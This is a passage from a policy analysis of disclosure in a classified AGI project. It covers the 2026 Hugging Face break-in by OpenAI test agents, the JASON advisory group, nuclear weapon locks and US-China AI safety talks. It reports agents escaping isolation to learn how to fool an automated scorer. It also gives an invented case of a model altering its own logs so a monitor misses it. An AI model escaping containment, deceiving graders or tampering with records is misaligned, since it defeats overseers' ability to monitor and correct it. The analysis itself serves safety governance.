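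### The Hugging Face reports

The closest AI example so far concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published a separate 91-page report the same day.

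OpenAI's report contains several lessons about operating practice that don't depend on how the attack worked. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and they took the system offline. OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. It told the public the next day.

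OpenAI also found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Other developers can look for impossible tasks in their own tests without learning how the agents escaped.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let the three investigators see during six days at its offices. The table compares this with what they and OpenAI published.

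| Material | What the investigators received | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and files | More than 70,000 | Selected examples |
| Records of agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Summaries, paraphrases and at most 30 direct excerpts from the reasoning |
| OpenAI's researchers | Conversations with nine | What the investigators chose to report |
| The main model | No access | No access |
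| Training of the main model | Some background | Some examples and a trend, with other details withheld |
| OpenAI's planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI's own description |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

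Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt, computer code and real examples of the agents' messages. Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its own systems in its July account. A classified project would also have difficulty withholding such details if an accident reached another organisation, because the victim would have its own records and might publish first.

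The two August reports also differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. A developer who read only OpenAI's account might hide the answers better and do nothing about a model's incentive to deceive the scorer. Access to the underlying records changed the lesson, even though the investigators could not publish most of them.

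The investigation still left out how training produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. A reader commenting on a repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that federal transport accident investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for fuller investigations, which it expects would take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgements during drafting.

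Existing law did not require this much disclosure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends both, along with mandatory reports of near misses.

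In October, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat its operator's limits. The guidance provides ways to report both these incidents and near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

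A bill introduced in November is meant to reduce that fear. It would create a federal investigations board that could not assign legal liability in its reviews, and would set rules for protecting sensitive material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A similar board could suit a classified project if it had investigators with clearances and could publish the lessons without the project's consent.

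### One incident in three releases

A project can prepare its releases while staff still remember the incident. In this invented example, a model called M4 tampers with the record of its own actions. The version for cleared staff might read:

> On 3 March, M4 attempted 400 programming tasks. A missing file made 60 of them impossible. In 23 of those 60, M4 broke the rules and altered its activity log to hide it. The monitor read only that log and missed 21 cases. The test team dismissed an alert on 5 March as a false alarm. An engineer discovered the changes on 12 March by comparing the log with network records. The annexes contain the prompts, M4's commands and reasoning, and the training stage at which the behaviour appeared.

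The version for developers outside the project leaves out the model's name, the exact numbers and the annexes, but adds advice:

> A model facing impossible programming tasks broke the rules and altered its activity log to hide it. A monitor that relied on the log missed most cases, and the test team wrongly dismissed an early alert. The behavior went undiscovered for nine days. Developers should look for impossible tasks in their tests, store logs where models cannot change them, compare the logs with a second record, and have someone outside the test team close alerts.

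The public version is shorter again:

> In March, an AI model broke the rules of an internal test and altered records to hide this. Staff wrongly dismissed an early warning and took nine days to discover the problem. The model did not reach any outside system. The project has changed how it stores records and handles warnings. An independent inspector will report by 30 June on whether the changes work.

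Each reader loses something different.

| Reader | Can still learn | Cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | How to reproduce the behaviour, trace its cause in training and test a fix | Whether models outside the project do the same |
| Developers | Which weaknesses to look for and which practices to change | How often the model did this, or whether their own training would produce it |
| The public | That a model deceived its overseers, and how well the project responded | Whether the account is complete, until the inspector reports |

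All three versions include the staff's mistakes, because removing the dismissed alert or the nine-day delay would not protect any technical secrets. The sample classification guide already separates an incident's cause and remedy from the full record.

If many laboratories used the same vulnerable monitor, the project could warn them privately and wait a short, fixed period for them to change it before publishing the developers' version. It could also adapt that version for the US-China incident channel announced in September. Inside the project, every team that runs similar tests should get the full version, even teams in other compartments, because they may be about to make the same mistake.

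## Using cleared scientific advisers as intermediaries

Readers of a public incident report have to trust someone who has seen the full record. Cleared advisers could fill that role for a whole AGI project by examining the secret evidence and telling outsiders what they concluded. The best-known American example is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government since 1960. Its public conclusions have influenced decisions about nuclear weapons, but government agencies choose most of the questions it studies and control how much of its work the public can read.

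### How JASON works

About 20 atomic physicists founded JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances. JASON's own managers invite new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The Pentagon appoints most of its other scientific advisers, and many of them come from the defence industry.

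A JASON study starts with a question from a sponsor, always a government agency. JASON works with the sponsor until the question is specific and answerable, and refuses questions about policy. The members then meet for six weeks in the summer in La Jolla, California, where they work from scientific first principles and occasionally do experiments. The sponsor gets the report. In 2011, between half and three-quarters of the studies were classified, though some classified reports have an unclassified summary.

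The Pentagon once asked JASON to study an electric rail gun for the army. JASON found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that nobody could realistically make it small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. Finkbeiner could report few such cases, because JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its advice and most of its reports go into secret programmes.

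### Nuclear testing and plutonium

In 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The Energy Department asked JASON how much small underground tests, with yields of up to about 500 tons of TNT, would help maintain confidence in existing weapons. The group, which included several experienced weapon designers, concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons without such tests. Most modern weapons use fusion gas to boost the first stage of the explosion, and designers would learn little about whether a weapon worked from a test too small to ignite the gas.

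The public got a short summary with the conclusions, the main reasons and the authors' names. The analysis of particular weapons stayed secret, so outsiders could follow the argument about boosting but could not check how much margin for error each weapon had. Within days, President Clinton announced his support for a complete ban, and he signed the treaty in 1996. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing him to sign. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because some senators doubted that the weapons would stay reliable without tests.

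The 2006 study was about pits, the plutonium cores that start a nuclear explosion. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages it, and the government wanted to know how long the pits would last. JASON reviewed work by the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun remedies. The oldest pits in service were then less than 50 years old. The unclassified summary included the general evidence on how plutonium ages but not the pit lifetime for each weapon type.

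Outsiders still used the conclusion almost 20 years later. The Office of Senator Warren cited the study in a letter from members of Congress about the government's plans to make new pits. The conclusion also became simpler as people repeated it. Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), an opinion article, says the study confirmed pits would last at least 100 years, without mentioning the exceptions. A short summary is easy to misquote when few people can consult the full report.

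### The sponsor's power over the group

JASON gets its budget from the studies that agencies buy. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told it to accept three new members. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. According to the Nautilus Institute, the Defense Department provided $1.5 million of JASON's annual budget at the time, and the Energy Department and other agencies provided $2.25 million. But the other agencies' money also passed through DARPA, so losing one sponsor threatened the whole group. A more senior Pentagon office rescued JASON a few months later.

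The same weakness reappeared in 2019. In late March the Pentagon told MITRE, the nonprofit company that manages JASON's contract, to finish work by 30 April. WAMC reported that the Pentagon said it no longer needed JASON's advice. According to Gizmodo's *Secretive Group of Elite Scientists Saved From Pentagon Budget Cuts*, military leaders presented the decision as a way to save money. The saving would have been small. At the $850 daily fee members received in 2004, six five-day weeks of work by 35 members would cost about $900,000.

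The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was planning three JASON studies at the time. *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* (Leone, 2019) lists their subjects as plutonium ageing, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. The NNSA stepped in on 25 April with a contract lasting until January 2020. Members of Congress from both parties protested in May, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019). FAS reported in December 2020 that the Pentagon had requested no money for the group in its next budget, but Congress had authorised $3 million.

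JASON survived and was still working through MITRE in March 2026, when it finished the summary of a new study of plutonium ageing. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon was punishing the group for a particular finding in 2019. But members would still have learned that one office could close the group at a month's notice, and they might soften a report without being asked.

JASON's advice on plutonium gives some evidence about whether this happens. In November 2019, seven months after the NNSA rescued JASON, the group sent the agency a letter urging it to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while research on ageing continued, as described in Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*. This suited the NNSA, which wanted to build new factories. The advice could also have been sincere, since new pits would be insurance against a surprise.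 The 2026 study weakened the agency's case, although the NNSA was again the sponsor.

### The plutonium summary of 2026

Congress had required the new study. JASON (2026) defined a pit's lifetime as ending when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a weapon's performance. It found that the pits were "aging slowly" (Arms Control Today, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). Its summary, dated 25 March, was unclassified, but a notice on the front limited distribution to the NNSA and its contractors.

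When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested the study, the NNSA blacked out the entire text. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, the group complained that the agency might be suppressing results that contradicted its programme. The NNSA released the summary in full in mid-August, according to the group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). SRS Watch, which is suing the agency over pit production, says the full report remains secret.

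The delay lasted about 20 weeks and probably mattered, because the summary came out about a month after the 16 July deadline for public comments on the environmental effects of the production plans. SRS Watch's lawyers had asked for the study ten days before that deadline.

Critics quickly used the finding. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argued that the NNSA was cutting corners on safety to fix a problem JASON had not found. The finding let outsiders challenge one of the agency's main arguments without learning how any weapon works, which is what a public summary from cleared advisers should make possible. The finding doesn't settle whether the country needs new pits, because the government also wants them for new warhead designs.

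An AGI project could keep a finding that its safety methods were failing from influencing the decision on its next training run, even without classifying the advisers' summary. It would only need to restrict the summary's distribution until after the decision.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Even when a summary is prompt, readers have to trust people who can't show their evidence. In 1967 four JASON members studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* reports that war games suggesting such weapons might help had alarmed JASON members. The four concluded that the weapons would do little good against scattered forces and could be disastrous if the other side copied the tactic. Their report stayed secret until 2002. The physicist Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had largely expected this conclusion, and that he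 would not have helped otherwise.

The analysis may have been right anyway, but anyone who saw only the conclusion in 1967 could not have checked whether the authors had chosen assumptions to suit it. The same problem would arise with AGI advisers who had taken sides on how hard alignment is before they joined.

A small group can also absorb the outlook of the people it advises. Many of JASON's founders had worked on the Manhattan Project or trained under people who had. In 2011 its incoming head had been a member for 14 years, less than the median, and only a tenth of the members were women. In its early years the group consisted of physicists, but by 2011 about half its members came from other fields.

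JASON's 2017 report on AI for the Pentagon is now mainly of historical interest. It described AGI as a small research area that attracted more attention than its results warranted. Many computer scientists agreed at the time, so the report may show how easily eminent outsiders adopt the assumptions of the field they consult.

JASON's defenders reply that secret science would get even less scrutiny without it. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do much of this work and can't send it to ordinary journals for review, so an error can survive for years. JASON's members have careers elsewhere and could earn far more as industry consultants, which makes it easier for them to deliver bad news. They gave up DARPA's money rather than accept its candidates for membership. They also told the State Department that crickets, not microwave weapons, probably explained the sounds that American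 diplomats had recorded in Cuba. Long membership also helps, because members remember what the government has tried before.

Officials who had sponsored studies told Finkbeiner that JASON's members could be arrogant and naive but were reliably objective. The officials also said they ask JASON only when they really want the answer. This is good evidence that the answers are candid, but it also means an agency can avoid an unwelcome finding by not asking. Congress has dealt with this by ordering some studies itself, including the 2026 one.

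### The President's science advisers

The study of AI risks that the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission in October 2026 uses a different kind of adviser, the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The President appoints its members, and their work is usually public. The White House account of the meeting, as NDTV reports it, includes no promise to publish the findings, and no later announcement appears to have settled whether they will be published.

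The council tends to publish its work. In 2024, President Biden's council discussed a report on AI in scientific research in public for nearly an hour and then approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. By law, federal advisory committees must generally hold open meetings, but officials can close meetings that deal with classified matters. Much of the new study could involve secrets, so officials could close those discussions and still publish a summary.

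The council is also close to its sponsor. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists the council's co-chair, David Sacks, among the outside participants in the task force. Sacks was previously the administration's AI czar, so he may help assess risks that his own policies were supposed to manage. The same article reports that the task force intends to rely mainly on industry to manage AI risks. Advisers who concluded that industry couldn't do so would contradict their sponsor's starting position.

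### Terms of appointment for an AGI project

An AGI project could let its advisory group choose its own members, as JASON does, and avoid some of JASON's weaknesses by agreeing on terms with the group before it starts work. The figures in the table are suggestions.

| Subject | JASON's usual practice | Terms for an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Sponsors propose them; JASON can refuse | The advisers choose at least half |
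| Access | Depends on the study | Direct use of any model, plus test records and staff |
| Timing | Mainly six weeks each summer | A core group works all year |
| Public summary | The sponsor decides whether and when | The advisers write it; it appears within 60 days |
| Disagreement | Usually one joint report | Any member can publish a dissent |
| Money | Contracts for individual studies | Five years' funding that the project can't cancel |

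The advisers' right to choose questions matters because a narrow question can produce a true but misleading answer. When the project asks whether a new monitor catches more deception than the old one, the advisers might prefer to ask whether either monitor catches enough, or what leaders did after the last warning. JASON avoids policy, and AGI advisers could likewise let others decide whether the project should continue. But they should be able to say whether the evidence supports the project's safety case.

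Direct access to the model lets advisers find problems that the staff missed or left out of a briefing. They could write their own test tasks and run them without telling the team that trained the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no access to the main model, so they could study what it had done but could not run new experiments on it. The weights could stay on the project's computers, since advisers need only run the model and, for some tests, inspect its internal activity.

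Finding suitable advisers would be harder than it was for JASON. A university physicist in the 1960s had no commercial use for the details of a warhead, but a leading AI researcher may work for a company that would pay a great deal for a better training method. The project could bar advisers from paid work for AI developers during their service and for a year afterwards, though this would exclude many of the best-informed people. The project could also keep out a critic by calling her a security risk, so a security office outside the project should decide who gets clearance and explain any refusal so that the candidate can appeal.

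The advisers should write the public summary themselves. Reviewers could remove only passages that match a row marked secret in the classification guide, and the rest would appear on the sixtieth day with any gaps marked. The project should also announce each study and its publication date at the start, so that outsiders can draw conclusions if a study does not appear on time.

Suppose outsiders think there is an even chance that the project's containment is sound. The advisers would approve sound containment 90% of the time and unsound containment 20% of the time, and the project publishes only favourable summaries. If a favourable summary appears, the chance of sound containment rises to about 82%. If the announced date passes with no summary, it falls to about 11%. But if outsiders think there was only an even chance that a study took place, it falls only to about 38% when no summary appears.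 A project that can commission studies in secret can therefore withhold unfavourable ones with much less damage to its reputation.

Published dissents would show how much the advisers disagreed, as the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper did. For example, a summary might report that seven of nine advisers consider a monitor adequate for the current model, while the other two add that nobody has tested it against a model with information about how the monitor works. Other laboratories could learn which test to run from that summary without it revealing any method. Dissenters could remain anonymous if they feared for their clearances or their next appointments, but the number on each side should always be public.

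## Sharing safety findings with rival states

In the 1960s the United States helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer by telling it about permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a stolen or misused weapon from going off. It later refused to give China and Pakistan the engineering details. These decisions are the closest precedent for a classified AGI project trying to make a rival's systems safer but not more powerful. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not said publicly what they will share.

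### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link blocks a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's history *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) traces these locks to concern about American bombs at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than an American sentry. Some officers objected that a lock might fail in wartime or that the code might arrive too late. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

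That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The United States reportedly offered its technology again in 1971. The Soviet Union built its own locks, though outsiders can't tell how much the American information helped.

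A state can share such a lock at four levels of detail.

| What the state shares | For a nuclear lock | What it reveals | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | A weapon can refuse to arm without a code | Almost nothing | Announced it publicly in 1962 |
| The general principle | The lock interrupts the arming circuit | Little | Shared basic designs with the Soviet Union |
| The engineering | Where the lock sits in the warhead and how it resists tampering | Part of the warhead's design | Refused China and Pakistan |
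| The device | A working lock | Whatever a rival can learn by taking it apart | Refused Pakistan |

In the 1990s, China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear warheads. Clinton administration officials refused because they feared that the details would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked.

The United States considered helping Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and it forbids helping any other country to make nuclear weapons. Government lawyers concluded that the treaty and American law ruled out sharing the locks. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment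 for detecting nuclear material.

Pakistan had reason to hesitate too, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Fitting the lock would probably also have required them to reveal how their warheads worked. They later said they had developed their own code locks.

American officials helped France, an ally, with its warheads in the 1970s. French scientists described their plans, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track. The Americans didn't have to hand over a design, but this method can still reveal a lot, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from about a million.

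### Why complexity matters

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain this record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that sharing depends on the technology as well as on a state's willingness to help its rival. The first locks were simple, so American officials could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Later locks were more complex and more closely tied to the warhead's design. To share technology like that, scientists from both countries need to know each other well enough to pass on practical knowledge without revealing secrets.

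American and Russian weapons scientists developed such relationships after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their laboratories began working together in 1992, and in 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information about warhead safety and security. American contacts with Chinese laboratories were weaker and ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

Ding's explanation is plausible, but he has only a few cases, and politics changed along with the technology. Russia in 1994 was poorer and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and Americans worried that someone might steal Russian weapons. These circumstances could have led to much of the cooperation even if the locks had stayed simple.

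Scientific contact takes a long time to build and can end quickly. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates the start of scientific cooperation between the two countries to the political opening of the early 1970s. They opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

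RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the locks that later cooperation may depend on experts having worked together earlier. If an AGI project waits until it has an urgent finding to contact rival scientists, it may find that none of them trust its own.

### Which areas of AI safety are safest to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of work:

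- Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used to train it.
- Protocols are agreed procedures, including safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents.
- Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.
- Evaluations are methods for testing what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

Each area of safety research that rival states might work on together can be rated on four risks. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

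| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | A relative gain for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | A chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

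Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rank the areas any further. Scoring their risk ratings as 0 for minimal, 1 for minimal to moderate and 2 for moderate gives totals of 0 for protocols, 2 for verification, 5 for evaluations and 6 for infrastructure. These ratings are judgements, and none of the paper's authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate the risks differently.

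Protocols are relatively low-risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The two sides can also limit verification to facts they have agreed to check, though inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security. Shared computers are riskier because someone could use them to train dangerous systems.

The risk of sharing evaluations depends heavily on what they test. A rival could improve its own models with the techniques that testers use to bring out dangerous abilities. One early example was telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is much less risky.

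One objection to the ranking is that it measures only risk. If protocols are safe to share because they contain nothing new, sharing them may not prevent many accidents. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the benefits of cooperating in each area.

We can test this objection with the numbers from the earlier break-even example, in which each week of lost lead added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose sharing a protocol removes 0.5 points of risk and gives up no lead, while sharing an evaluation method removes 2 points but gives up some lead. The evaluation method is the better choice if it gives up less than 3 weeks, since at 3 weeks its net reduction is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, the same as the protocol's. A state that shared only the lowest-risk material would miss this larger reduction.

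The objection is weaker for protocols that work only if both sides adopt them. Neither country can create a common definition of an AI incident alone, and agreeing on one could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without revealing any new science. The ranking is therefore a sensible guide to where rivals should start, but it is a poor measure of how valuable each finding is.

### The US-China dialogue in 2026

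US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of AI safety talks.

Xi visited Washington in September for a two-day summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line. Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

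The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcomes in similar terms. But it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides in the dialogue expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could mean sharing procedures, such as how long to test a model and who has to approve its release, which would be fairly safe. It could also mean sharing the tests themselves, which fall into one of the riskier areas in Bucknall and colleagues' ranking.

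Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presents this as one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it does not require either government to share safety findings.

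Other results were vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work together on "reasonable regulations", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). The White House did not respond to a request for more information before publication. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two sides will also write an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

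Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention an agreed definition of an incident, a starting date for the channel or the exchange of test methods that Bessent expected. The leaders had planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The governments were also competing throughout this period. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If he is right, support for the dialogue could weaken if China catches up, even though several of the race models described earlier predict the most danger when competition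 is close.

### Legal limits on sharing

American export rules can treat sending technical information abroad as an export. The main commercial rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. A project could therefore publish a declassified finding more easily than it could send an unpublished one to Beijing. The rules for military technology are stricter, and US policy is to deny licences for exporting it to China.

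This complicates limited sharing. To give Chinese officials a finding before publishing it, the project might need a licence as well as approval from the release authority. The government could issue a general licence in advance for narrow categories, such as incident warnings, because a warning delayed for weeks by legal review may arrive too late.

The November chip rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese testers might therefore need an exemption to run a joint experiment on American computers, even if they never saw the model weights.

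### Suspicion on both sides

Each government may also suspect that the other wants safety talks mainly to gather intelligence. Chow reports that former American officials argue the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but Chinese officials can read it too and decide to say less.

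Concern about sharing safety tests with a rival state is reasonable, because tests reveal weaknesses. If a project reports that its monitor misses 40% of deceptive answers, a rival learns how often an attack on the monitor might succeed. Even without the score, the choice of tests may show what the project's staff worry about. The two sides could start by sharing tests for common faults both already know about, such as sycophancy.

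Bucknall and colleagues mention a partial solution for more sensitive tests, which is to run them inside a secure computing environment. Early trials suggest that this lets one party test another's model without revealing the test questions to the model's owner. But the tester would still learn something about the model, and both sides would have to trust the environment.

A rival could also share a false finding, such as a report that a promising alignment method makes large models deceptive. A project that believed the report might abandon a method that works. The rival could also supply a monitor that ignores a secret signal, much as Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a secret switch. Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side could design jointly developed verification tools in a way that lets it cheat.

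A project can protect itself by preferring findings it can repeat. It could try the suspect alignment method on several of its own models and check whether they become deceptive. If it can't repeat the result, it should treat the report as a reason to run more tests rather than as a fact about its own models. For shared software, Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the code and paying people to find hidden flaws. General ideas are easier to trust because the recipient builds the working version itself, as with the first nuclear locks.

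### Deciding what counts as an incident

Many events could count as an AI incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times preview of the summit, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. He also asks who would be at each end of the line.

The two governments could define an incident by its cause or by its effects. The American guidance on control incidents defines them by cause, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, although it did not involve Chinese systems. If the definition covered only harm to the other country, neither government would have to report a dangerous failure at home until the same fault caused damage abroad. But a broader definition would require each side to tell a rival about faults it was still trying to fix.

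A compromise would be to require each country to alert the other when one of its AI systems enters the other's networks without permission, or might soon do so. Each side could also report domestic failures voluntarily. Before the Shenzhen summit, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the problem that neither government has a clear way to show that an AI agent's break-in was not a deliberate attack. The alert would help with this.

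The channel would also have to work before anyone knew what had caused an incident. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took four days to find evidence that its own agents were involved. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, the American government might have had nothing definite to say during that time. The first message could report that an investigation had started and say when the next message would come.

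The two countries' armed forces already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they meet regularly to review how well those rules work. Global Times reports that they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. The countries remain rivals, but their officers can discuss a dangerous encounter under rules they have already agreed on. The AI channel needs similar rules, as well as practice messages so that its first use isn't during a crisis.

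### An order of sharing

A classified AGI project could begin with information that reveals little and share more only if each exchange goes well. The order in the table is a suggestion based on the nuclear cases and on Bucknall and colleagues' ratings.

| Step | What the project shares | What the rival may learn about the project | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact details and a proposed definition of an incident | Almost nothing | Both sides name an office that answers at any hour |
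| 2 | General warnings, such as "models can alter their own activity logs" | That the project has probably seen the problem | The rival can act on the warning without the details |
| 3 | Incident alerts and general remedies | Roughly what its models can do | Both sides have agreed what to report and how to use it |
| 4 | Tests for common faults | What the project measures | The tests contain no techniques for making models more capable, and the rival shares tests too |
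| 5 | Results of tests on its own models | Its strengths and weaknesses | The rival provides comparable results, and each side has some way to check them |
| 6 | Alignment methods and monitors that work | How the project trains or controls its models | The expected reduction in risk outweighs the lead lost |
| 7 | Access for joint tests on each other's models | Much of what the models can do | The testers have worked together before, and the weights stay protected |

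The first three steps resemble the talks RAND recommends holding with China on risk management and incident reporting, which it considers safer subjects than technical work. They are also roughly like sharing the idea and general principle of a nuclear lock. The sixth step is closer to sharing the engineering or the device itself, which the United States refused to do with China and Pakistan. The project would not share its model weights at any step.

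The project should reconsider the order for each finding. A test for sycophancy may reveal less than an alert about a serious incident, even though tests come later in the table. The condition for the sixth step also has to account for the possibility that the rival will take more risks because it feels safer.

If the rival breaks a condition, the project can stop or go back to an earlier step, but it can't take back what it has already shared. Each step should therefore be worthwhile even if no later one follows. For example, an agreed definition and a working communication channel can help prevent a misunderstanding even between countries that never share a test.

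In an emergency, the project may have to skip some of its usual steps. Suppose it discovers that a common training method makes very large models try to escape, and it knows that a rival is about to use that method. It could immediately warn the rival, identifying the method and describing the danger but leaving out its own model's design and the full experimental record. The project should decide in advance who can approve such a warning, since the rival's training run might start before an ordinary review is finished.

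## Judging whether partial disclosures can be trusted

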